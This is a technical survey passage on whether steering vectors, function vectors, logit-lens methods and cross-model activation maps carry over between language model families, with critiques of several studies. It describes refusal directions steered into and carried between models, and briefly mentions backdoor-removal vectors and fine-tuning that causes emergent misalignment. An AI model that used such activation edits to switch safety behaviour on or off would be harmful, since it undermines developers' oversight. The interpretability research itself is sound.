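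All five submarine models passed on prompts about military topics, which suggests that at least some of the autoencoder's features kept their meaning after the extra training. Only one of the seven Italian-food models passed on food prompts, and only on one of two measures. The team used a single autoencoder at one layer and didn't train a new one on any of the tuned models. The failures could therefore mean that the features no longer fit the new weights, or that this autoencoder would have missed the Italian-food quirk in any checkpoint.

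## Steering and function vectors tested on several families

A steering tool can load two model families correctly, write to the intended activation in both, and still change the behaviour of only one. Researchers have tested for this by running the same methods on as many as 36 models, and found that the effects differ between families, between a base model and its chat version, and between tasks on a single model.

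### Building the vectors

A steering vector usually comes from pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions, each followed once by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the answer that doesn't. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

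v = mean(h_l with the desired answer) − mean(h_l with the other answer)

A function vector represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite. It comes from in-context examples. A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will usually continue with "slow", although nobody has told it what the task is. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the original recipe. Researchers average the output of every attention head over many prompts with ten examples each. They then give the model prompts with random, uninformative examples, insert one head's average at a time, and measure how far each restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the n heads that help most:

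v_task = ā_1 + ā_2 + … + ā_n

Adding αv_task to the residual stream should make the model respond to "fast" with "slow" even when the prompt contains no examples. Task vectors, a related method, replace h_l with the activation from a prompt with examples, and require no search for heads.

### Three methods on many more models

The studies that introduced these methods used only a handful of models. Da Silva and colleagues tested the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, they compared each model's accuracy using the vector without examples to its accuracy using five examples without the vector. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

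| Method | Half | 90 percent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original strength and head counts | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

With the original settings, function vectors fell short of 90 percent in four out of five combinations. Searching over settings helped a lot, but the vectors still fell short in almost half. The searched figures are optimistic because each is the highest score across all the settings tried for layer, strength and number of heads.

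The settings that worked varied between models. GPT-J, which the original study examined extensively, needed only 2 of its 448 heads in the vector for naming capitals. On the same task, the vector for Mistral-7B-v0.3 had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. The assumption that a few heads carry the task therefore describes GPT-J well but not Mistral. Some models did not respond at any layer.

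Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer and head counts, attention types, vocabulary sizes and other features, and found no pattern that explained the differences. Gemma 2 9B stood out because the logit lens gave its top token a probability near 1 even in the early layers. The team suggests that this is because Google trained the model by distillation from a larger one. But the paper's formula for the lens leaves out the final norm, and Gemma 2 multiplies its embeddings by a large constant, so the result could be an artefact if the code follows the formula.

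The third method, DoLa, aims to make models more truthful. It uses the logit lens to get a prediction from an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability rises between that layer and the last:

score(token) = log(p_final(token) / p_early(token))

DoLa's developers had reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on nine other models using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found a clear gain on only one, Pythia 6.9B. Five hardly changed, and three got worse on at least one measure. The eight models without a clear gain include two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the result did not carry over even to later Llama models.

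The original gain was also too large because DoLa's developers had added up scores that were always positive, which favoured longer answers. On one measure for Llama 1, correcting this reduced DoLa's score from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the unmodified model. On the strictest measure, the corrected method showed no gain at the developers' cutoff for unlikely tokens (0.25 against 0.26), and reached 0.32 only after the team removed the cutoff.

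### Steering where the logit lens fails

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint from April, reports that steering towards an answer can work even when the logit lens can't find that answer in the model's activations. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in those cases.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The vectors are a simpler kind of function vector, computed as the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on the same prompts without them. Each task has eight phrasings, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Building the vector from one phrasing and testing it on another gives 56 directed pairs per task, and 4,032 across all tasks and models. Among tasks where steering worked at all, changing the phrasing lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 percentage points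 on average.

Changing the model mattered much more. The first column of the table below shows the average of the steering accuracies Nadaf reports for the 12 tasks, and the last column shows the vectors' average length.

| Model | Steering, all tasks | Capitals, five examples | Capitals, steered | Steerable but not decodable | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 4 of 12 | 20.5 |
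| Llama instruct | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1 of 12 | 16.4 |
| Gemma base | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0 of 12 | 283 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 of 12 | 277 |
| Mistral base | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0 of 12 | 9.7 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 3 of 12 | 12.6 |

Some tasks worked on all six models. Forming plurals, for example, reached at least 0.85 on each, but naming a word's category ranged from 0.09 on base Llama to 0.90 on base Gemma. The two Llama checkpoints also differ from each other about as much as base Llama differs from base Gemma.

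A task counts as decodable if, at some layer, the lens puts the right token in its top ten for more than 10 percent of prompts. It counts as steerable if steering accuracy exceeds 10 percent. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. The lens and the vector both worked in most cases, though Nadaf emphasizes the 10 that were only steerable.

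The contrast between 10 and 3 depends on how steering accuracy is calculated. Nadaf defines it as the mean over phrasings, but the published counts match the accuracy for the best phrasing. In the best-known example, capitals on base Llama, accuracy is 0.88 by the best phrasing and 0.67 by the mean. Applying the stated definition to the paper's own tables largely removes the asymmetry, giving 9 combinations that are only steerable and 8 that are only decodable. However, three of those 8 concern reversing the sentiment of a sentence, where the lens only has to choose between positive and negative and could pass by guessing.

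Nadaf applies the lens to prompts without the vector, which also makes a failed readout less surprising. On 7 of the 10 steerable-only combinations, the unsteered model gave the right answer less than 10 percent of the time, so there was little reason to expect the lens to show it.

Stronger decoders support part of the claim. A restricted tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each entry of the activation but not mix entries, made almost no difference. A small neural network trained on the activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. To check this network, Nadaf trained a copy on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the network put the right colour in its top ten at least 82 percent of the time on every model, but the copy did even better, so both had only learned which colours were common.

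The families appeared to differ most in the lens's readings after steering. On Mistral instruct, the object-colour vector raised the lens's score from 0.01 to 0.92. On base Llama, the capitals vector left the score at 0.08 or below at every layer. Nadaf proposes that the vectors write the answer into Mistral's residual stream, but in Llama and Gemma they redirect later computation without leaving a readable trace.

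This explanation has a problem at the last layer, where the logit lens should reproduce the model's prediction. If steered Llama names the right capital most of the time, that capital should appear in the lens output there. It may be missing because Nadaf accepts an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens covers only the next one. The lens test may also check for the wrong token, since many tokenizers have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space. Either problem could make families look different when only their tokenizers or styles of answering differ. Comparing the lens output at the last layer with the steered model's next-token prediction would show whether this happened.

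### Predicting success from the logit lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), another preprint from April, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Billa measures how often the logit lens ranks the right token first at each layer, and finds that steering works best for the concepts and layers where this rate is high.

Each of these vectors points towards one answer. For the target "Europe", Billa averages the activations on prompts whose answer is "Europe", subtracts the average on prompts whose answer is "Asia", and adds the difference to the "Asia" prompts. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Europe". The main test used up to 24 such two-answer concepts on five models. The table gives the rank correlation between a concept's best lens score and its largest steering effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the concepts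 in the same order.

| Model | All concepts | Concepts with a lens score above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Many concepts had lens scores and steering effects near zero, which accounts for much of the agreement in the middle column. Without them, the measure was only moderately useful on Pythia and Gemma. Billa links this to the models' size, but the smallest of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has the highest correlation. Each figure in the last column is based on 9 to 14 concepts, so the differences between families are uncertain.

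The measure also helped to choose the layer. On Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, layers with higher lens scores had larger steering effects, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.93. This is partly because both tend to rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the overall correlation on Gemma from 0.78 to 0.51. As a demonstration, Billa built a vector to turn "London" into "Paris". On Gemma-2-2B, it had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default, but at layer 22 the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". On OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the vector had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13. Adding prompts about Berlin would help test whether the vector also affects other cities, since the Jacobian lens's France-to-China swap also changed one Gemma model's answer for the capital of Germany.

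Billa's lens should match the model's accuracy at the final layer, but on Gemma's geography prompts it scores 28 percent there, while the model gets 60 percent right. Billa attributes similar drops on Qwen and Pythia to a mismatch between norms, but suggests that Gemma's final layer represents information differently. That can't explain the gap, because the lens and the model should apply the same norm and unembedding to the same final-layer vector, so an unusual representation would affect both equally. Hugging Face's library usually returns the last hidden state with the final norm already applied, so the code may be applying it twice. The problem seems limited to the final layer, which Billa excludes when choosing where to steer.

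Two models in the study, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B (which uses linear attention), are not transformers. Both showed the usual pattern, with no correct readouts for roughly the first three-quarters of the layers and a sharp rise after that. Billa did not try to steer either one, so the paper's evidence that the lens predicts steering covers only transformers.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once the vectors are compared.

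| | Nadaf | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| The vector represents | A task, such as "name the capital" | One answer, such as "Europe" |
| Outcome | Right answer within the generated text | Rise in one token's probability |
| Lens score | Right token in the top ten | Right token first |
| Where steering works best | Often in early layers | In the last third or quarter |

A capitals vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't point towards either. If Nadaf builds it by averaging activations for 15 countries, the direction for "Paris" appears in at most one of them, and averaging shrinks it to a fifteenth. Features that all the prompts share, such as the request for a capital, keep their full size. Decoding this vector with the unembedding should therefore give unrelated tokens, as Nadaf found. The vector works best in early layers because later layers must still combine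 the request with the country.

Billa's "Europe" vector contains the same answer every time. Adding it near the end of the model raises the score for "Europe" almost directly if the vector aligns with that token's row in the unembedding. The logit lens measures the same alignment.

The papers do conflict over how far Billa's rule extends. Billa advises that steering with a difference of averages will have negligible effects if the lens score stays below 0.05 at every layer. Nadaf's vectors are also differences of averages, and several worked well where the lens score was below 0.05. The rule should therefore apply only to vectors that represent a single answer. A direct test would build both kinds of vector from the same capitals prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies used, add them at the same layers and score them the same way. If the account above is right, the "Paris" vector will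 work only in late layers and the capitals vector mainly in early ones.

### A predictor that doesn't use the unembedding

Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for a predictor in the activations themselves. Their best measure divides the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations it came from:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance with the desired answer + variance with the other answer)

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the predictor in September 2026 on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six instruction-tuned models. Across datasets and layers, its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.77 and 0.81 on two Qwen 3 models, 0.82 and 0.81 on two Gemma 3 models, and 0.69 and 0.75 on two Llama models. This is good evidence that the predictor works across these families. The correlations compare datasets and layers within each model, so they don't show that the same vector strength has the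 same effect in different models. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test free-form text, where steering can make a model less fluent.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the similarity of vectors' directions is a less reliable guide to whether steering works. Vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions on Qwen3.5 9B, but steering worked consistently on only one dataset, GPQA. On Gemma-3 4B, the effect on GPQA was close to zero. A developer who tested only on GPQA would have ranked Qwen as easier to steer, but the largest cross-dataset effect was on Gemma-3 12B with MMLU.

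### Three explanations of a null result

If a vector works on one family and has no effect on another, the code may be wrong, the layer or strength may be unsuitable, or the second family may lack the mechanism that the method relies on. Three tests can distinguish between these explanations.

| Test | Coding error | Unsuitable layer or strength | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole residual stream from another prompt | Often gives the wrong output | Gives the other prompt's output | Gives the other prompt's output |
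| Try every layer and a wide range of strengths | Often no effect | An effect at some settings | No more effect than random vectors |
| Give examples of the task and no vector | Score may be implausibly low | Model does the task | Model may do the task by other means |

The copying test replaces one prompt's activations with another's at every position of a layer. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the model must then produce the second prompt's output, because later layers receive exactly the same input. This doesn't hold for designs like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which look up the input tokens again partway through. A tester should run several pairs of prompts in one batch, since a hook that edits only the first prompt would pass with a single pair.

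Copying can't reveal errors in scoring, so the test with examples matters. Billa's first attempt at arithmetic on Mistral failed because the tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit, and the code looked for the marker. After the fix, the model got 64.5 percent right. Nadaf's results on Mistral may contain a similar fault. Mistral instruct named only 10 percent of capitals correctly after five examples, while both Gemma models named all of them. A model of this size surely knows more capitals than that, so the poor steering result of 0.27 is weak evidence about function vectors in Mistral.

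Testers need to search for the right layer and strength on each model. A vector added at a fixed length of 20 would be about as long as Nadaf's average vector for base Llama but only 7 percent as long as the one for base Gemma, so a tester could easily conclude that Gemma is hard to steer. The search should use different prompts from the final evaluation and include random vectors of the same length as controls. Testers should also check results for individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts. An average of zero could also hide large effects that cancel out.

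Even if the code passes and the search finds nothing, the model may be unable to do the task, rather than lacking the mechanism. With five examples, base Llama named a word's category correctly only 9 percent of the time, and steering did no better. Base Gemma reached 92 percent with examples and 90 percent with steering. So the vector's failure on Llama isn't evidence that Llama handles tasks differently from Gemma.

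The best evidence that a model lacks the mechanism a method relies on comes from looking for that mechanism directly. DoLa assumes that true answers become more probable relative to false ones between the early and late layers. Da Silva and colleagues tracked both kinds of answer through the layers and found that, in many models, both stayed improbable until the same layer and then became more probable together. In those models, the early layers contain almost nothing that could help separate true answers from false ones. This would explain why changing DoLa's settings had so little effect on most of the models.

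## Carrying a tool from one model to another

In the steering studies above, researchers built a new vector for every model they tested. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could move a tool built in one model into others. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered pairs of source and target models. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a finding from one family can hold in others.

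### Translating between residual streams

Because a direction is defined in the coordinates of its own model, one from Qwen2.5-7B can't go straight into Gemma-2-27B. Armstrong and colleagues therefore fit a map for each pair. They run the same prompts through both models, take the residual stream at each prompt's last token, usually halfway or three-quarters of the way through the network, and scale it to length one. With X for the source's vectors (one row per prompt) and Y for the target's, both with their averages subtracted, they find the matrix W that minimizes

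‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression. The first term measures the error in predicting the target's activations, and the second penalizes large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. The penalty's strength, λ, is the value that gives the best predictions on prompts left out of the fit.

A direction δ_S in the source model, computed as the difference between two average activations, becomes δ_S W in the target model. Fitting the map W requires no labels for which prompts are harmful or which answers are correct.

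The team carried three tools from one model to another. The first is a refusal direction, which should make the target model refuse harmless requests when added to its residual stream. Refusal serves here only as an example of a behaviour that researchers can steer. The second is a correctness direction, which ranks the candidate answers to multiple-choice questions from either ARC-Challenge (school science) or TruthfulQA. The third is a sentiment probe, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. The last two tools only read the model's activations and don't change what it does.

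For each tool except the probe, the measure of success is recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E_native is the result with a tool built from the target model's own labelled examples, and E_0 is the result with no tool. Phi-3-mini refused 92 percent of harmless prompts when steered with its own direction. If it refused 2 percent without steering and 47 percent with a direction carried over from another model, recovery would be (47 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 50 percent.

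The three controls, each with the same magnitude as the real tool, were a random direction, a random direction orthogonal to the target model's own direction, and a random direction from the source model sent through the map. The last control matters because a map could turn almost any input into a direction that the target happens to be sensitive to.

### The map's training text decides the result

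The table gives recovery in percent, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. For the sentiment probe, it gives accuracy instead. The targets' own sentiment probes were 89.5 percent accurate.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 [37, 70] | 16 [−23, 46] | 77 [69, 85] | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 [99, 106] | 88 [66, 101] | 98 [97, 100] | 89.6 |
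| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 [80, 96] | 73 [41, 93] | 82 [79, 86] | 88.6 |
| GSM8K only | 2 [0, 3] | −66 [−95, −34] | 15 [3, 24] | 57.5 |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0 [0, 1] | −149 [−185, −116] | −3 [−13, 5] | 47.5 |

The ordinary questions were 5,400 prompts from nine domains. Task prompts are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool works on, such as reviews for the sentiment probe. A map fitted only on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, transferred almost nothing between models. Negative values mean the tool ranked answers worse than the model's own probabilities did.

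In one example, the team asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. Once the fitting data included task prompts, it declined to help, in the same words as when steered with its own refusal direction.

Once the map included task prompts, refusal tools transferred as well across families as within them, with recovery averaging 102 percent in both cases. Recovery was 101 percent even from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B. Results on ARC varied more, because tools from the two smallest source models recovered from −25 to 89 percent, depending on the target. The correctness and sentiment tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models, though the team tested only four base models.

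Without task prompts, average refusal recovery depended heavily on the target model, ranging from 12 percent on Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent on Gemma-2-2B. A developer who had tested the ordinary-question map only on Gemma-2-2B could have reported that directions transfer well between models, even though they barely transfer to Qwen2.5-7B.

Armstrong and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling models rather than pairs, because the pairs are all drawn from the same 11 models. This is the right choice, and it makes the intervals two to three times as wide. But it doesn't account for similarities between models of the same family. Phi and Mistral contribute one model each, so the uncertainty about a sixth family is probably larger than the intervals indicate.

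How useful a carried tool is depends on what researchers could have built directly in the target model. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless task prompts, the carried refusal direction reached 103 percent, but a direction the team built in the target from the same 32 prompts reached 97 percent. Carrying therefore saved no labelling, although it is evidence that the models have corresponding mechanisms. The sentiment probe is a better case for carrying. With 10 unlabelled reviews added to the map, the carried probe was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

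### Coverage in two dimensions

A few task prompts help so much because ridge regression can learn how a direction translates only if the training prompts vary along it. The map shrinks a tool's component along each main axis of the training data to a fraction s/(s + λ) of its original size, where s is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations from their average along that axis. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score c as the tool's length after this shrinking divided by its length before, so c runs from 0 to 1.

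Suppose both models have residual streams with two entries, and the target holds the same information as the source but with the entries swapped. A source tool (3, 4) should then become (4, 3). Let λ be 1, and let the training prompts vary along the source's first entry with s = 99, so the map keeps 0.99 of that component. The mapped tool then depends on how much the prompts vary along the second entry.

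| s along the second entry | Fraction kept | Coverage score | Carried tool | Angle from the target's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | (0, 2.97) | 53° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | (2, 2.97) | 19° |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | (3.96, 2.97) | 0° |

In the top row, no training prompt changes the second entry, so the map drops the larger part of the tool without any error. Thousands more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few that differ in the second entry would.

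Similarly, training on the right topic was not enough for ARC. Recovery was only 16 percent, even though the ordinary questions used to train the map included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was trained on questions alone.

Carried tools generally did better when the coverage score was higher, across all pairs, maps and random draws. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two sets of questions, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

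These thresholds do not apply to other tools. The ordinary-question map had similar average scores for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64), but it recovered 16 percent of the gain on ARC and 77 percent on TruthfulQA. The score also measures little about the target, because the target's activations affect it only through the choice of λ. With the map's training text fixed, coverage had almost no correlation with how much refusal a pair recovered (−0.05).

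Armstrong and colleagues prove that good coverage makes the expected carried tool point in nearly the same direction as the native tool, but the proof assumes that the two models correspond linearly on the tool's own prompts. Whether they do is much of what a tester would want to find out about a new target model. The assumption looks reasonable for the models in the study, since a more flexible, curved map predicted activations only slightly better than the linear one.

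Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by three of the same researchers, found that a map trained on one domain of reasoning failed on another in all 20 model pairings. The new study reproduced the failure, then removed it by fitting a single map on all nine domains. It measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Maps fitted on one domain averaged 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. The map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. Leaving a domain out of the fit lowered the score on that domain to −0.62, so fitting a map on eight varied domains was not enough to make it work on a ninth.

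### What still had to be set for each model

A direction carried from one model to another doesn't specify the layer or strength at which to apply it. The team found both for each target model by testing that model's own refusal direction. They expressed strength as a multiple of the target's typical residual norm, which should correct for differences in scale, such as Gemma's vectors being much longer than Llama's. The strength needed to make a model refuse half of the harmless prompts still varied eightfold.

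The last three columns below give the highest percentage of harmless prompts that a model refused, across all strengths tried, when the team added the model's own direction at a given depth.

| Model | Working strength | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
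| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 63 |

The tool worked halfway through the network on the two smaller Qwen models, but at that depth it had no effect at any strength on Qwen2.5-72B. Applying it three-quarters of the way through every model would have made it work on Qwen2.5-72B but fail on Llama-3.1-8B. The strength needed also varies within a family, differing by a factor of four between the two Gemma models and between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

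Some tools did not work even in the model they came from. Mistral-7B refused only 9 percent of harmful prompts, and its own refusal direction induced refusal on just 20 percent of harmless ones. On ARC, the correctness direction lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 37 to 34 percent and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's only from 45 to 49. The team excluded these models as targets for the tools that failed in them, which left 100 pairs for refusal and 90 for ARC, while TruthfulQA and sentiment used all 110. The exclusions make sense because recovery is divided by the native effect and is meaningless when that effect is close to zero. But the 102 percent recovery for refusal therefore describes only models already known to respond to a refusal direction.

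Checking that a carried tool works on a new model takes labels from that model. The carried tools used no labels from the target, but the evaluation used them to build the native tool, choose the working strength and check the depth. The team therefore established separately for each checkpoint that the method worked. A user who carries a refusal direction to a twelfth model without such a test has to guess its settings, and a bad guess can greatly change the result. Averaged over the targets, the carried directions induced refusal on 10 percent of harmless prompts at a strength of 0.1 and on 80 percent at 0.8.

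*VERS* (2026) reports that a direction mapped from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of every larger model tested in the same family, up to 235 billion parameters, with its strength tuned for each model.

### When random directions do as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a much less encouraging result with the same type of map. Syed fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on insecure code. This training can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, and these models mainly did so by putting code in answers where it didn't belong. For each model, Syed computed the direction from its average activations before fine-tuning to its average activations after, then subtracted that direction while the model answered 115 prompts.

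A model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51. Random directions of the same length did very little in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while Gemma was borderline. Directions carried from another family reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs, but in all six a random direction achieved at least half of the reduction. Compared with matched controls, none of the carried directions had a specific effect.

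Syed's figures suggest that the size of the edits is a possible cause. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, random vectors as long as the model's own direction changed at most two answers. The direction carried from Gemma removed 43 cases of stray code, and its random control failed the test, so that control must have removed at least 22. This difference within one model suggests that the carried edit and its control were much larger. A large enough disturbance would suppress stray code whatever its direction. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving native, carried and random directions the same length in each target. Repeating Syed's comparison at a strength where random vectors do nothing would show whether the carried directions have a specific effect.

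Syed's result could also be partly due to gaps in the data used to fit the maps. Armstrong and colleagues cite the result as a sign that the evidence is mixed, and they attribute mixed results in general to the text used for fitting. But they demonstrate this only for failures between domains, and they did not rerun Syed's experiment. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations", which could mean paired activations from two models or activations from before the fine-tuning. If they came from before the fine-tuning, the fitting data did not include the change the maps had to carry. Syed also worked at the final layer, where Armstrong and colleagues' maps predicted the target less well than at mid-depth (R² of 0.34 against 0.47).

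Oozeer and colleagues reported successful transfers in 2025, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Armstrong and colleagues describe that work as transferring vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. The maps were trained on each task's own data, so they may have worked because that data covered the task well.

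Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) is harder to interpret. It covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models and measured how often steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives the rates as 71.0 percent for carried vectors, 68.0 percent for native ones and 65.7 percent for the baseline, and notes that the carried vectors' advantage was not statistically significant. The recovery formula would give 230 percent for these rates, which is meaningless because the native vectors barely beat the baseline. Agarwal also found that transfer got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such drop for refusal, and their two smallest targets recovered 97 and 102 percent.

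Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a separate test on newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen3.5-9B, whose layers mostly use linear attention. They fitted their maps on neutral text and used them to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models. They mapped steering vectors from source to target, since a steering vector is a change to the activation. A probe scores an activation, so they in effect mapped the target's activation back to the source and scored it there.

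Carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The result fits the partial recovery that Armstrong and colleagues got from ordinary questions. Armstrong and colleagues never tried steering with their correctness and sentiment tools, and this result is a reason not to extend their findings on those tools to steering. Sadeghi and Becker also found that, even within a single model, the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best steers it.

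## How far one tested family supports a claim about the others

Armstrong and colleagues tested 110 pairs of models before claiming that tools carry over between them. Most claims of broad compatibility rest instead on an argument that developers seldom write down:

1. Open decoder models share a skeleton: a residual stream, layers that add to it, and an unembedding.
2. The tool touches only that skeleton.
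3. The tool worked on one family.
4. Therefore it will work on the others.

### The argument, premise by premise

Model families mostly do share a basic structure. Even Mamba, which has no attention, and Qwen3.5, which has ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, keep the residual stream. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is the clear exception, with four residual streams.

Model families often share a basic architecture, but tools less often depend on that architecture alone. The logit lens comes close, but it applies the final norm, which Gemma scales differently from Qwen2.5. TransformerLens reimplemented attention using Llama's way of pairing rotary dimensions, which was wrong for ERNIE 4.5. Steering hooks depended on whether a layer returned a tuple. Billa's arithmetic test on Mistral depended on how the tokenizer splits a digit.

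A tool reported to work on one family can still fail on some models in that family. In *JLence*, the France-to-China swap didn't affect the answer for Germany's capital on Qwen2.5-7B but changed it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A refusal direction worked at the halfway point of two smaller Qwen models but had no effect at that depth in Qwen2.5-72B.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the tool succeeded on the first family because of the architecture rather than something training put into the weights. Da Silva and colleagues' results count against this, since function vectors for naming capitals needed far fewer attention heads in GPT-J than in Mistral.

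He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared models that shared GPT-2 small's architecture and a training recipe and differed only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". For each model, the team looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. A set qualified if copying its activations from another prompt switched the model to that prompt's answer more than 95 percent of the time.

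Some models needed two heads and others three, although all were at least 98.9 percent accurate. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the count jumps whenever a set of heads crosses the threshold. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A tool could handle this variation by searching for the heads in each model, but not by reusing a stored list from the first model.

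When an interpretability tool passes a test on one model family, the result supports a claim about another family only as far as the second family shares the properties that made the tool pass. Those properties differ between the five validation levels.

| Level | What a pass depends on | Support from one family's pass |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs | Module names, shapes, return types | Good for the same architecture, fair for other decoders |
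| Outputs match the original | Every detail of the arithmetic | Weaker: ERNIE 4.5 ran with logits off by up to 13.6 |
| The tool reads and writes the intended activation | Where the hook sits, and the library version | Weaker: the same embedding hook differs by a factor of 32 between Marian and M2M100 |
| The readout is informative | The trained weights | Little: the Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens on GPT-2 |
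| The effect is specific | The trained weights, the prompts and the strength | Little: the Germany control failed on Gemma-2-9b-it |

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* shows that a tool's code can pass its checks on a model and still produce a poor readout, as happened on GPT-2.

### What a run of passes can rule out

Testing more families helps, but slowly. Suppose that a share p of all families would fail a test, and a developer draws n families independently and at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

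p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all passing | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

An interpretability tool that passes a test on one model family could still fail on all the others. A tool that works on only one family in 20 has a 5% chance of passing if its developer picks the test family at random.

For a best guess rather than a bound, someone who starts out considering every failure rate equally likely should put the chance that the next family passes at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n passes and no failures. That is two-thirds after one pass and 86 percent after five. The estimate should be higher for whether the code will run, because the families share structure, and lower for whether steering will work, because trials of function vectors on many models were disappointing.

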